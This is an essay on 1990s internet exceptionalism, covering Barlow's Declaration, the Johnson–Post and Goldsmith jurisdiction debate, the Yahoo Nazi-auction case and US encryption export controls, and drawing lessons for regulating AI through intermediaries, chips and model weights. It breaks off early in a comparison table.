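# Internet exceptionalism and its lessons for AI governance

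## What the early internet's champions claimed

Internet exceptionalism is the view that the internet differs so much from earlier media that ordinary law cannot or should not apply to it. Many lawyers, activists and officials held some version of it in the 1990s, and people who write about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) now look to that decade for lessons. The best-known statement of this view dates from 8 February 1996, when President Bill Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, a broad revision of American communications law. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, wrote a reply that night at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the governments of the industrial world that they were not welcome online and had no sovereignty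 there.

Barlow was reacting to a part of the Act that made it a crime to put indecent material online where minors could find it. His cover note gave a polemical reading of this as a $250,000 penalty for swearing on the internet and a ban on discussing abortion openly. He also resented hearing powerful men at Davos talk about controlling a network that few of them had ever used, as he recalled in an essay that the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2016) published on the twentieth anniversary. And he had a deadline to meet for a book of photographs called *24 Hours in Cyberspace*, which he had agreed to write something for. The editors found the result too controversial to print. Barlow e-mailed it to about 600 friends, and by his own count some 10,000 websites carried it within a month.

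Barlow argued that cyberspace lies within no country's borders, and that no government has just power over its users because they never consented to be ruled. He held that law ultimately depends on physical force, which can't be used on online identities because they have no bodies. He also argued that legal concepts of property, expression and identity don't apply online, because they are based on matter and there is no matter there. He expected users to deal with real wrongs under their own social contract, built on the Golden Rule. He named seven states, including China and the United States, that were putting up guard posts against liberty, and predicted that the posts would fail once the network was everywhere.

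In *Remarks on Signing the Telecommunications Act of 1996*, Clinton (1996) quoted Thomas Jefferson on how ideas pass from one person to another like a flame, a passage Barlow had used as the epigraph to a 1994 essay on copyright. Clinton promised that the law would guarantee a diversity of voices and said he would send a copy of it into cyberspace. He and Barlow wanted much the same thing from the network, but they disagreed about regulation, because Clinton thought an open market needed rules to stay open and Barlow thought the rules were the danger.

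### Three claims that came as one

Barlow claimed that governments had neither the moral right to rule the internet nor any "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". In *Kozinski and Goldfoot on Cyberspace Exceptionalism and Internet Regulation*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2010) summarized this as the message that governments should not and cannot regulate the internet. These are separate claims, the first about legitimacy and the second about power. Barlow also predicted that the network would let anyone, anywhere speak without fear.

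Different evidence bears on each claim. Successful prosecutions count against the claim about power but don't affect the claim about legitimacy, since a government's ability to jail bloggers doesn't prove that it is entitled to. A state can also have the right to stop an online fraud but no means of finding the fraudster. People may gain voice and freedom even in a country whose courts enforce libel law online, and a few companies could still come to control a network beyond the reach of every state. The social prediction about voice and freedom can also come true for a while and then fail. Khoo (2026) argues in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet* that the early web did deliver new freedom to communicate, but that a small number of companies and authoritarians later captured it.

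Disputes about legitimacy also continue after disputes about power are settled. In spring 2026, after Meta and Google were held liable in two American lawsuits for harm caused by the design of their platforms, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2026) returned to Barlow's text. The group did not doubt that courts had power over the companies, and it welcomed the outcome, but it worried about New Mexico's argument that encrypted messaging on Instagram had endangered children.

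Some of the claims do depend on one another. Barlow wrote in 2016 that online freedom had rested on "the simple lack of enforceable jurisdiction" and on the open design of the network. If that is its foundation, the freedom ends when enforcement arrives. His other foundation, consent, does not depend on enforcement, but he had weakened it himself in 1996 by granting that users "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies", since people need their bodies to use the internet. Twenty years later he conceded to the journalist Andy Greenberg (2016), in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, that a government can imprison or torture an internet enemy whom it tracks down in the physical world. He still maintained that conditions online do not favour control. Encryption hides what people say, and new drug markets opened after the FBI caught the founder of Silk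 Road, an online black market. This claim is weaker than the one in the Declaration but much better, because it concerns how difficult control is and how long it lasts.

Barlow had company among lawyers and officials, though they did not all share his reasons. David Johnson and David Post made the case against territorial law online in a law review article the same year. Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner said he would deregulate completely if he had a magic wand, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argued on economic grounds that regulation would distort a young market and stifle its growth. His advice against regulating can be good even if Barlow was wrong that governments had neither the power nor the right to regulate the internet. But Magaziner made an exception for intellectual property, which he thought needed strong protection online, whereas Barlow had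 expected copyright law to be the main tool of censorship.

### Why governments were supposed to be powerless

The reasons behind the claim about power were already clichés by 1997, when the legal scholar James Boyle called them the "Internet Trinity" in *Foucault in Cyberspace*. They were three slogans, based on the technology of the network, the geography of its users and the nature of its content. Boyle wrote that people had to believe in them to be accepted among the internet's enthusiasts.

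John Gilmore, another founder of EFF, said, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." The technology behind this claim is packet switching. The sending computer cuts a message into small packets and marks each one with the network address of its destination. Routers, the machines that pass traffic along, forward each packet by whatever path is open, so two packets from one e-mail may travel by different routes. The receiving computer puts the packets back in order, and the sender resends any that went missing. Because no central exchange handles all the traffic, a censor cannot control it by seizing a single switch.

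Boyle called the slogan technologically accurate and added that the internet's original purpose was to survive a nuclear war. That story is popular but doubtful, and Boyle (2019) left it out when he quoted his old passage in *The Past and Future of the Internet*. A more serious problem is that the slogan describes only the middle of the network. Rerouting does not help a user whose own access provider has cut the connection.

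The comparable claim about AI rests on complexity instead of routing. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls that social media companies insisted their systems were too complex to regulate and that only the builders understood them. Belli sees the same argument being made about generative AI.

Barlow said, "In Cyberspace, the First Amendment is a local ordinance." The First Amendment protects free speech in the US Constitution, and he meant that one country's highest law is only a local rule on a worldwide network. A network address tells routers where to deliver packets, but the address itself doesn't identify a country. As Boyle noted, a reader can fetch a document from five thousand miles away as easily as from five. A ban in the reader's country may therefore never affect the publisher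 or the host, the company that keeps the publisher's pages on its servers.

Boyle warned that distance weakens good laws along with bad ones, and that people who rely on being out of the state's reach, without constitutional protection, are vulnerable if the state can reach further than they thought. In AI policy, the argument from geography is now often an industrial one, that a country that regulates alone will end up importing the technology from countries that did not. A June 2026 post on the technology policy blog Techdirt makes this argument about Europe, quoting *The Economist* on how heavy regulation left European firms behind and their governments dependent on American suppliers.

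The slogan "Information wants to be free" comes from the writer Stewart Brand. It rests on a premise about content, that copying a song or a theorem costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Barlow went further and described information as a form of life that reproduces and adapts. Boyle remarked that, on this view, regulating the internet is like trying to prohibit evolution.

In AI, the closest equivalent to a song file is a set of model weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts until a model performs well. Together with the model's design, they make up the trained model, and they fit in files that anyone can copy. The AI version of Brand's slogan is therefore that once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can call them back. But a large model is of little use without compute, the chips and processing time needed to train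 and run it. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that developers train their models on cloud infrastructure (in effect, other companies' data centres) and that people reach those models through search engines, browsers and app stores. This infrastructure and these services are harder to copy than a file.

Boyle had some sympathy for each slogan but accepted none in full. He complained that people who repeated them pictured law as a command backed by threats. They overlooked what a state can do by having private firms enforce its rules, or by backing a technology that enforces them.

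### Did Barlow mean it?

The Declaration has long been an easy target. In 2015 an essay in the Washington Post argued that Barlow's philosophy had shaped the technology industry and that "we've reaped what he sowed". Barlow replied in a letter, and Cindy Cohn, then EFF's executive director, later built a defence on it. In the letter, as quoted in Cohn's *Inventing the Future* (2019), Barlow said he had known all along that he and his friends were building the most complete surveillance system imaginable, and that he trusted future Googles with it no more than he trusted governments. He wrote, "So I predicted Utopia, hoping to give Liberty a running start." Cohn concludes that he was using prediction to try to invent the future.

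In *Barlow's Legacy*, the novelist and EFF activist Cory Doctorow likewise reads Gilmore's slogan as "a prescription as much as an observation". In his reading, Gilmore was telling the engineers who kept the early network running that their methods for repairing faults would also work against censors. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Barlowian Internet*, adds that Barlow urged people in a direction but never suggested that it was inevitable.

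The letter is weak evidence by itself, since Barlow wrote it nineteen years after the event and under attack. His actions before 1996 are stronger evidence. He, Gilmore and Mitch Kapor founded EFF in 1990 in response to government raids on online bulletin boards, and Doctorow is surely right that nobody founds such an organisation because they are relaxed about the future. But the danger in those raids came from governments. ECAEF's *Cyberspace at thirty* (2026), a retrospective from a free-market institute, observes that Barlow expected states rather than corporations to threaten freedom, and in the Declaration companies appear mainly as old information industries lobbying for copyright laws. Cohn finds only "smatterings" of concern about corporate power in Barlow's early writing.

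Masnick's point about inevitability is harder to accept, because Barlow kept contradicting it. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), he regretted the Declaration's pompous style but said there was little of its substance to retract. In 2016 he told Greenberg that cyberspace was "naturally immune to sovereignty and always would be". He said in the same interview that success had never been a "slam dunk" and took work from activists, but then admitted to "a kind of Marxist sense of the inevitability of this shift". His one large concession that year was about self-government. He said that in most ways the organic rules he had hoped for had not developed, and that it had been naive to expect the Russian mob to respect a consensus.

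This defence changes how to read the prediction about society. If the promise of a world where anyone may speak was meant as encouragement, it was a goal, and missing a goal is not a factual error. The defence also shows that Barlow thought technology could do harm. But it does not make his claim about power correct. Cohn, a friend and ally, calls his assertions "factually wrong", since governments could always hold people accountable as long as their feet touched the ground in some jurisdiction. Barlow's private fears also matter little for anyone who acted on the claim. Boyle suggests keeping two Barlows: the libertarian of the famous essays, who is useful for classifying positions, and the more worried man of the less famous statements. The libertarian's arguments are the ones that spread.

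### Special treatment in both directions

Cohn also worried at the time that if the internet was too new for old law to apply, old rights might not apply either. In her own early talks, she took the opposite approach, comparing anonymous online speech to the *Federalist Papers*, which were also published under a pseudonym.

A legislature that accepts that the internet is unique may decide that it deserves harsher law. *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism*, which Goldman published in March 2009, describes three waves of special treatment. The first, in the mid-1990s, was utopian and favoured the internet. His example is Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what others post, even where a print publisher of the same words would be liable. He called the second wave paranoia. A Texas website let customers, including disabled people, hunt by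 controlling a real gun over the internet, with an employee standing by to override them. More than three dozen states banned the practice, and California also banned internet fishing. Goldman objects that regulators never explained why this was worse than hunting in person. In the third wave, lawmakers began to treat different kinds of website differently. They wrote rules for social networks, such as age checks, that did not apply to offline businesses or other websites. Policy Options (2018) proposed a fourth wave, repudiation, around the time that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Congress.

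Goldman dates the paranoid wave to the later 1990s, but the hunting website appeared in 2005, and Congress both favoured and burdened the internet in a single Act, which contained Section 230 and the indecency rules that enraged Barlow. The distinction between favour and burden matters more than their order, and it also applies to AI exceptionalism, the view that AI differs so much from earlier technologies that existing law and institutions do not fit it. Someone who holds that view may want AI developers left alone or may want a new regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart come close to the second position. They argue that the US government is stretching laws written for other industries to cover AI, and they want Congress to create an expert agency.

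Goldman thinks special treatment of the internet can be right, but he asks regulators to state how the internet is different and explain why that difference justifies a different rule. He thinks they usually fail to do so. One can ask the same of people who want an exemption. Barlow's Declaration names many differences but says little about why they justify one. For example, it says there is no matter in cyberspace, but this does not explain why someone who loses their savings there should have no court to go to.

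## How governments came to enforce their laws online

Barlow asserted that states were powerless online but gave little legal argument. Johnson and Post (1996) supplied one the same year in *Law And Borders*. They granted that borders make sense on land, where a person's location is linked to four things that law depends on: power, legitimacy, effects and notice. Holland (2005) explains each link in *The Failure of the Rule of Law in Cyberspace*. A state has power over the people and property inside its territory because it can enforce its rules there. Its legitimacy comes from the consent of those people. The effects of an act fall mostly on people nearby. A border gives notice because a traveller who crosses it knows that new rules apply.

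Johnson and Post argued that the Net cuts all four links. Data crosses borders unseen, in volumes no government has the resources to inspect. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium or Belize does. So no local public has a better claim than any other to make the rules, and the strongest claim belongs to the participants, wherever they live. As for notice, readers usually don't know where a server is, and an address ending in ".uk" may belong to a machine outside the United Kingdom.

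Johnson and Post's remedy was to treat cyberspace as a separate place with its own law. Its border would be the screen and the password, which nobody crosses by accident. The people who run and use each part of the network would make its rules. Courts would respect those rules out of comity, the courtesy by which courts recognise another country's legal acts, and governments would let users govern themselves, much as they let churches, clubs and stock exchanges do. But Johnson and Post thought states should defer only if the online rules do not seriously harm the vital interests of people who never visit the space. This exception is large, because someone libelled on a forum may never have visited it, and states most want to act in cases like that.

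### Goldsmith's reply

In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), the law professor Jack Goldsmith called those who believed that states could not regulate online activity, or could not do so legitimately, "regulation sceptics". He claimed only that regulating the internet was as feasible and legitimate as regulating any other cross-border dealings, not that it was a good idea.

Goldsmith thought the sceptics made three errors, one of which was to exaggerate how unusual the internet is. In an online sale or libel, a person in one country deals with or harms a person in another, and courts had handled such cases for decades. In the Hartford Fire case, London reinsurers had jointly refused to sell certain kinds of cover to American insurers. English law allowed this, but the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law because the refusal had substantial effects in the United States. Goldsmith thought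 the sceptics were still looking for the one country whose law properly governs each transaction. Lawyers had given up that search by the middle of the twentieth century, and now accept that several states may have a legitimate claim at once.

The sceptics also overlooked the difference between default and mandatory laws. A default law applies unless the parties agree on something else. The terms on Dell's website, for example, applied Texas law to claims about the site, wherever the buyer lived. A mandatory law applies regardless of what the parties want, to protect them from themselves or to protect third parties. Criminal, securities and antitrust law are all mandatory. Self-government online works well enough for default laws, which people can already rewrite by contract, but it can't replace mandatory ones, because two companies that agree by e-mail to fix prices can't consent on behalf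 of their customers. This is probably Goldsmith's most damaging point, since Johnson and Post had partly conceded it with their condition about outsiders.

Finally, Goldsmith thought the sceptics underrated states' tools. He imagined a Seattle bookseller, Digitalbook.com, that unknowingly sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to a customer in Singapore, where the law (in his example) treats the book as pornography. The sceptics feared that such a seller would have to obey every country's law at once. Goldsmith replied that any state can pass a law that covers the whole world, but can enforce it only against people who have a presence or assets in its territory, people it can extradite, and people against whom foreign courts will enforce its judgments. Foreign courts often refuse to enforce judgments that offend their own public policy, and extradition normally requires that both countries treat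 the act as a crime. Singapore could therefore do little to a bookseller with no presence or assets there.

This raises the opposite complaint, that publishers can escape any law by moving abroad. The sceptics made both complaints, although overlapping laws hardly matter if states can't enforce them online. Goldsmith answered the complaint about escape by arguing that a state can act on the local end of the connection. It can punish users, order access providers to screen material (China and Singapore already ran traffic through filtered servers), or regulate the equipment that receives it. He also predicted that it would become cheaper and easier for publishers to control where their material went. The technology for this was still crude in 1998, and a court in Paris tested his prediction two years later.

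### Yahoo in Paris

Yahoo, an American company, ran one of the most popular sites on the web, which included an auction service. The law professor Marc Greenberg (2002), in *A Return to Lilliput*, explains that any adult could list an item, and Yahoo told the seller who had bid highest, then left buyer and seller to complete the sale. The listings included hundreds of Nazi objects. French criminal law forbids the public display of Nazi emblems. Yahoo's French site generally kept to French law, but anyone in France could click through to yahoo.com.

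In April 2000 LICRA, a French anti-racism group, wrote to Yahoo threatening to sue unless it stopped the Nazi auctions on its site within eight days, but sued in Paris five days later. A union of Jewish students joined the suit. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to "dissuade and make impossible" access from France to the auctions and to any other site or service that defended Nazism or denied its crimes.

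According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), Yahoo argued that its services were for Americans, that its servers were in the United States, and that the First Amendment would prevent anyone from enforcing the order there. It also argued that complying was technically impossible, and that even if it were possible, the cost might put the company in jeopardy and to some degree compromise the internet as a space of liberty. Gomez agreed that the auctions were mainly for Americans, judging by the language, the currency and the delivery terms. But he held that Nazi objects may interest anyone, and that Yahoo knew it had French visitors because it showed them advertising banners in French.

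The court appointed three experts to examine the claim that compliance was impossible: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols. They had to assess what is now called geolocation, which means estimating where a user is, usually from their device's network address. The internet's authorities hand out addresses in blocks, which pass from large networks to access providers and then to customers. Anyone with a database of the blocks can trace an address to a provider, and often to a country. The method had large gaps. AOL's French customers appeared to be in Virginia, employees on a company's private network appeared to be wherever that network connected to the internet, and "anonymizer" sites replaced a user's address with another.

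The French association of access providers told the experts that 20.57% of connections used addresses that could not be recognised as French, so about 79% were recognisable. A survey had also found that 87% of people who went online from home used one of the association's members. The experts did not show a multiplication, but multiplying the two shares gives about 69%, which matches their estimate that Yahoo could identify some 70% of French users. This calculation treats every customer of a non-member as unidentifiable, so for people at home the result is, if anything, too low. But the survey did not cover people at work, whose company networks often hid their location.

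Laurie and Wallon proposed that Yahoo ask anyone with an ambiguous address to declare their nationality on their honour, and store the answer in a cookie, a small file on the user's computer. They expected address checks and declarations together to filter out nearly 90% of French users. To get from the 70% identifiable by address to 90%, Yahoo would have to identify about two-thirds of the remaining French users through their declarations, and the experts cited no data on how many would answer honestly. Cerf disagreed with his colleagues, writing that users could lie, that many refused or deleted cookies, and that people outside France might ask why a French order obliged them to state their location. At the hearing, however, he accepted that Yahoo could identify users' locations in the proportions the report gave.

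Gomez rejected the plea. Yahoo had called its method of targeting advertisements crude, and he answered that the company must then be either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers, neither of which seemed true. He also pointed to measures that did not depend on network addresses. Sellers usually put the word "Nazi" in their listings because it attracted buyers, so a filter on search terms would find most of the objects. Yahoo could also check delivery addresses, which bidders must give even if they hide their computer's location. It already refused to list human organs, drugs and live animals, so one more ban would burden it little. On 20 November he gave Yahoo three months to comply before a penalty of 100,000 francs a day began. Tagliabue (2000), in *French Uphold Ruling Against Yahoo on Nazi Sites*, put the daily penalty at $13,000.

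Yahoo had correctly argued that no technical solution would let it comply fully. The experts never found a perfect filter, but Gomez considered one that worked for most users good enough.

### Yahoo in California

Yahoo did not pursue an appeal in France. In December 2000 it asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States. Early in 2001, while that suit was pending, it banned from its auctions any item that could promote or glorify groups known for hatred or violence based on race. The ban applied to everyone using yahoo.com, including Americans. Even so, the California court later found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and Nazi-era stamps and coins still on sale.

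The American case went on for five more years, according to dates from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). In November 2001 the district court held that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the French orders. In 2004 an appeals panel reversed that decision because it thought the district court had no jurisdiction over the French groups. A larger panel of eleven judges reheard the case and dismissed it in January 2006 without ruling on free speech. In the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), six judges voted for dismissal, three because they thought the court lacked jurisdiction and three because they thought the dispute was not yet ripe for decision. In May 2006 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

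Judge William Fletcher, who wrote the main opinion, thought it extremely unlikely that Yahoo would ever have to pay a French penalty in the United States. His reason was that American courts do not collect foreign fines, which has nothing to do with free speech. The French groups never asked for the penalty anyway, because they considered Yahoo's new policy substantial compliance.

Yahoo maintained throughout that it had independent reasons for changing its policy. The timing suggests otherwise, since the ban came within months of the second order. Yahoo also had things to lose in France, where it had physical assets, according to *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, a review essay about the dispute. But other explanations are possible, since Tagliabue reported that eBay and other sites had also removed objectionable material after public criticism or threats of legal action.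 The case is therefore strong evidence that a website could locate most of its visitors in 2000, but weaker evidence that a French court made an American company obey.

### Acting on whoever is within reach

In 2006 Goldsmith and another law professor, Tim Wu, opened their book *Who Controls the Internet?* with the Yahoo case. Greg Ross, who interviewed Goldsmith about the book, quotes its conclusion that physical coercion by government "remains far more important than anyone expected". According to Movius (2007), the book's main argument is that governments keep control through coercion and through local intermediaries, which are firms that stand between users and what they want online.

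Suppose that someone abroad runs a site that is illegal in a country, and the government can't arrest them. The site still depends on search engines, access providers, banks and card companies for people in the country to find it, connect to it and pay it. Many of these companies have offices, staff and bank accounts within the government's reach, so the government threatens them instead. They are control points, meaning firms or facilities that an activity depends on and that a government can reach. A card company earns very little from any one foreign site and could lose far more in a fight with a regulator, so it usually drops the site. According to *Tangled Web*, a review of the book, even erratic enforcement can make it unprofitable for intermediaries to break the law. The review also mentions a "data haven" that entrepreneurs set up on an abandoned wartime platform in the North Sea.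 Such a haven can put a server beyond the law, but most of its customers and their banks are still on land, where governments can reach them.

None of this stops everyone. Goldsmith quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig: "A regulation need not be absolutely effective to be sufficiently effective." Some fifteen-year-olds get into bars with fake identity cards, but age limits keep most of them out. Most people want a forbidden thing only a little, so a modest increase in its price or the trouble of getting it is enough to put them off. The argument is much weaker where a single failure does all the damage. A filter that stops 90% of buyers will eliminate most of a memorabilia market, but an equally effective filter will not protect a secret, because one leak is enough to expose it.

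Lessig also explained why the sceptics had misjudged the technology. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he argued that law, social norms, prices and architecture all regulate behaviour, and that online the architecture is mostly software, which programmers can rewrite. In the 1990s, he noted, anyone at the University of Chicago could plug a computer into the network anonymously, while Harvard made users register their machines first. Both networks ran on the same internet protocols, so anonymity was the network managers' choice, and governments can influence such choices. Yahoo had already made location matter for its own visitors, without any government's help, in order to sell advertising, although Johnson and Post had thought location was by nature irrelevant on the Net. Orin Kerr, another law professor, notes in his review of Goldsmith and Wu's book that they give governments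 the larger role, crediting regulation with making the internet more "bordered". Yahoo's French advertisements suggest that commerce started this change and that governments then made use of it.

One of Boyle's examples of enforcement through private firms was a 1995 white paper on copyright, in which Clinton's officials argued that access providers were liable for their customers' infringements, even those they knew nothing about. Such liability gives a provider a strong reason to watch its customers and remove anything doubtful. Boyle was worried because constitutional limits bind the state but not the firm. At the end of the Yahoo case, for example, Fletcher concluded that because Yahoo called its new policy voluntary, any restraint on the speech it had given up was self-imposed and raised no First Amendment problem. If the French orders did prompt the policy, they restricted what Americans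 could buy and sell, and no American court ever ruled on whether they could do that.

European regulators have used the same approach against an AI company. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek about its chatbot. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, turned to intermediaries, reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and asking them to decide whether to block it in Germany. DeepSeek had no office in the European Union, but Kamp reasoned that it was serving Germans because it offered the app with a German description, much as Gomez had relied on Yahoo's French banners. Neither action affected the copies of DeepSeek's models that people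 had already downloaded to run for themselves.

### The forecasts of 1996

Johnson and Post wrote that US Customs had generally given up on electronic goods and claimed no right to make people declare the value of what they sent by modem. They were right about customs. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they repeatedly renewed the agreement. But governments taxed the same trade another way. From July 2003 the European Union required foreign companies that sold downloads to European consumers to charge value-added tax at the rate of the customer's country. It collected the tax from the seller, so it did not need to inspect anything at the border.

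They also expected banking and securities regulators to fail to impose local rules on a global market. They were mostly wrong. In 1998 the US Securities and Exchange Commission said it would generally leave foreign offerings on websites alone if the sellers took reasonable steps to keep Americans from buying. Under a 2010 US law, foreign banks had to report their American customers' accounts or lose 30% of many payments from the United States. Cryptocurrency came closest to what they predicted, because some exchanges claimed to have no home country. But the largest of these, Binance, pleaded guilty in an American court in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

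Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over bets on any foreign web page that a resident opened. Johnson and Post thought that such schemes would probably fail, but a Minnesota appeals court upheld the state's jurisdiction over an online betting business in 1997. In 2000 a New York jury convicted Jay Cohen, an American who had run a betting site from Antigua and had flown home to fight the charges. In 2006 Congress told banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites. Goldsmith had argued that easier gambling gives governments more reason to act, because it also means more fraud and more lost tax, whereas the sceptics thought that the number of online transactions would overwhelm regulators. Offshore sites still take American bets. But gambling law has come to depend on borders that the Net was supposed to erase, since licensed betting apps must now check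 that each customer is physically inside a state that allows them.

### What the sceptics got right

Post (2002) replied to Goldsmith in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*. He accepted that one online sale may be no harder for the law than one mail-order sale, but his objection was about scale. He asked readers to imagine a world map with a point of light for every event that has an effect in Singapore. In 1450 nearly all the lights would be in or near Singapore, and even in 1950 they would cluster there. A map of online events in 2002 would show lights scattered across the globe. A rule that lets each state regulate whatever affects it works tolerably when few acts cross borders, but it puts everyone under laws they never consented to when almost all acts do.

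Post's best evidence is a copyright case from 1995. A critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to an online discussion group, and the access provider Netcom had automatically copied them while passing them on. Under settled law, anyone who makes an unauthorised copy is liable, even if they do so unknowingly. Judge Ronald Whyte saw that this would make every similar server in the world liable, and he refused to hold Netcom directly liable. A rule that had worked for individual copies made no sense for a network that copied everything. *Law in the Digital Era* (2012), which revisits the debate for copyright, privacy and free expression, also concludes that scale matters and that old legal solutions need another look.

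Goldsmith's point about enforcement answers part of this objection, because most websites have nothing that a foreign state can seize, but a company with offices in fifty countries still faces fifty sets of laws. Holland sees a deeper problem. He concludes that governing the internet through territorial laws fails to meet the philosopher Joseph Raz's standards for the rule of law, though he leaves open whether the rule of law should outweigh the other purposes of law.

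The sceptics were also right that one country's rules can affect users everywhere. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them worldwide. Goldsmith replied that the spillover went both ways, because the groups also had effects in Germany, and that customers elsewhere could switch to dozens of other services. He also expected better filters to confine such orders to one country. Filters did improve, but Yahoo's policy of 2001 shows that a company able to treat countries differently may still prefer a single rule. Switching is also a poor remedy when a few services have most of the users.

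Johnson and Post were also right about evasion. They wrote that a determined person could make a connection appear to come from another place, and millions of people now do this with virtual private networks, which relay traffic through a computer in another country. But Johnson and Post wrongly treated the determined person as typical. The judge in Paris knew that some French collectors would get through, and he still thought it worth stopping the rest.

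## What can be controlled: encryption, chips and released AI models

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The regulation sceptics were closest to right about encryption, because the United States tried for some twenty years to keep strong forms of it out of foreign hands and largely gave up in January 2000.

### The encryption dispute

Until the 1970s few people outside governments had much use for encryption. A traditional cipher uses one secret key to lock and unlock a message, so the two sides must first share it safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each person has a published key that anyone can use to lock a message to them, and a private key that is needed to open it. Strangers can therefore write to each other secretly over an open network, as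 an online shop and its customers need to.

The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, feared losing access to them and tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. It failed, according to Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND Corporation. The press learned of a warning to an engineers' society that a symposium on cryptography would break arms-export rules, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency tried talking openly with academics, who came to accept a limited security review of their work. Vermeer attributes the policy's early success to this agreement and its later failure to the loss of it.

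The export rules classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell them abroad. By the early 1990s it could easily get one only for weak products, typically those with 40-bit keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, searched for a 40-bit key on some 120 workstations and two supercomputers, and broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days. The American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken him 2⁸⁸ times as long to search.

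In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free public-key encryption program for ordinary computers. A bill in the Senate called on communications companies to ensure the government could read their customers' messages, and he wanted PGP in circulation before the bill could pass. Friends put it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

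Meanwhile, the Clinton administration tried to promote strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. The chip encrypted each call with a new key and sent a copy of that key along with the call, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two government agencies each kept half of the second key, an arrangement known as key escrow. With legal authority, the police could collect both halves, recover the call's key and listen to the call.

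Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, and few customers outside the government did. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a way around the escrow. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, with only 65,536 possible values, to test whether the block was genuine. A user could generate false blocks until one passed, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but refused permission for a floppy disk containing the same programs. PGP's supporters took advantage of this difference between print and disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned about 6,000 printed pages to rebuild a newer version.

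Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, with Cindy Cohn, who later defended Barlow, as his lead lawyer. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed two to one in May 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and the best-known ruling that code is speech never became settled law in that court.

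By then the policy had lost most of its support. A 1996 report from the National Academies had concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The rules of January 2000 let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. They also let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

PGP fitted on a floppy disk, so one person could export it in a few minutes. Journals had published the mathematics since the 1970s, so foreign programmers could write their own encryption products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of these from 35 countries. American controls could keep American companies out of that market but couldn't stop foreign companies from selling in it. Demand had also grown as banks, hospitals and online shops moved onto the internet, and this turned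 much of the software industry against the NSA.

The export controls lasted more than eight years after PGP spread abroad, so its spread alone did not end them. Vermeer judges that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption worldwide, but that motivated users, probably the ones who most worried the security agencies, got it anyway. The controls also did lasting damage. To comply, engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force some browsers and websites to use them.

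Governments then found ways around encryption. A US law of 1994 already required telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, and a British law of 2000 allowed courts to jail suspects who refused to hand over their keys. In 1999, FBI agents investigating Nicodemo Scarfo, an alleged mobster who used PGP, secretly installed a device on his computer that recorded his password as he typed it. When agents arrested the founder of Silk Road in 2013, they seized his laptop while it was open and unlocked. These methods mostly work on one person at a time, so encryption still reduced what governments could learn through mass surveillance.

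### A test for control points

A technology is easier to control when it has few suppliers, because a government can watch or threaten five companies more easily than five hundred. It is also easier to control when copies are expensive to make, which limits the damage from one leak, when inspectors can find it, and when users can't easily replace what the government takes away. Encryption software was hard to control on all four counts, but not every layer of AI resembles encryption.

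| Layer | Suppliers | Cost of another copy | Visibility | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software in the 1990s | Hundreds, in dozens of countries | Almost nothing | Low | Easy |
| Advanced chip manufacture | A handful | Billions of dollars for a factory | High | Very hard |
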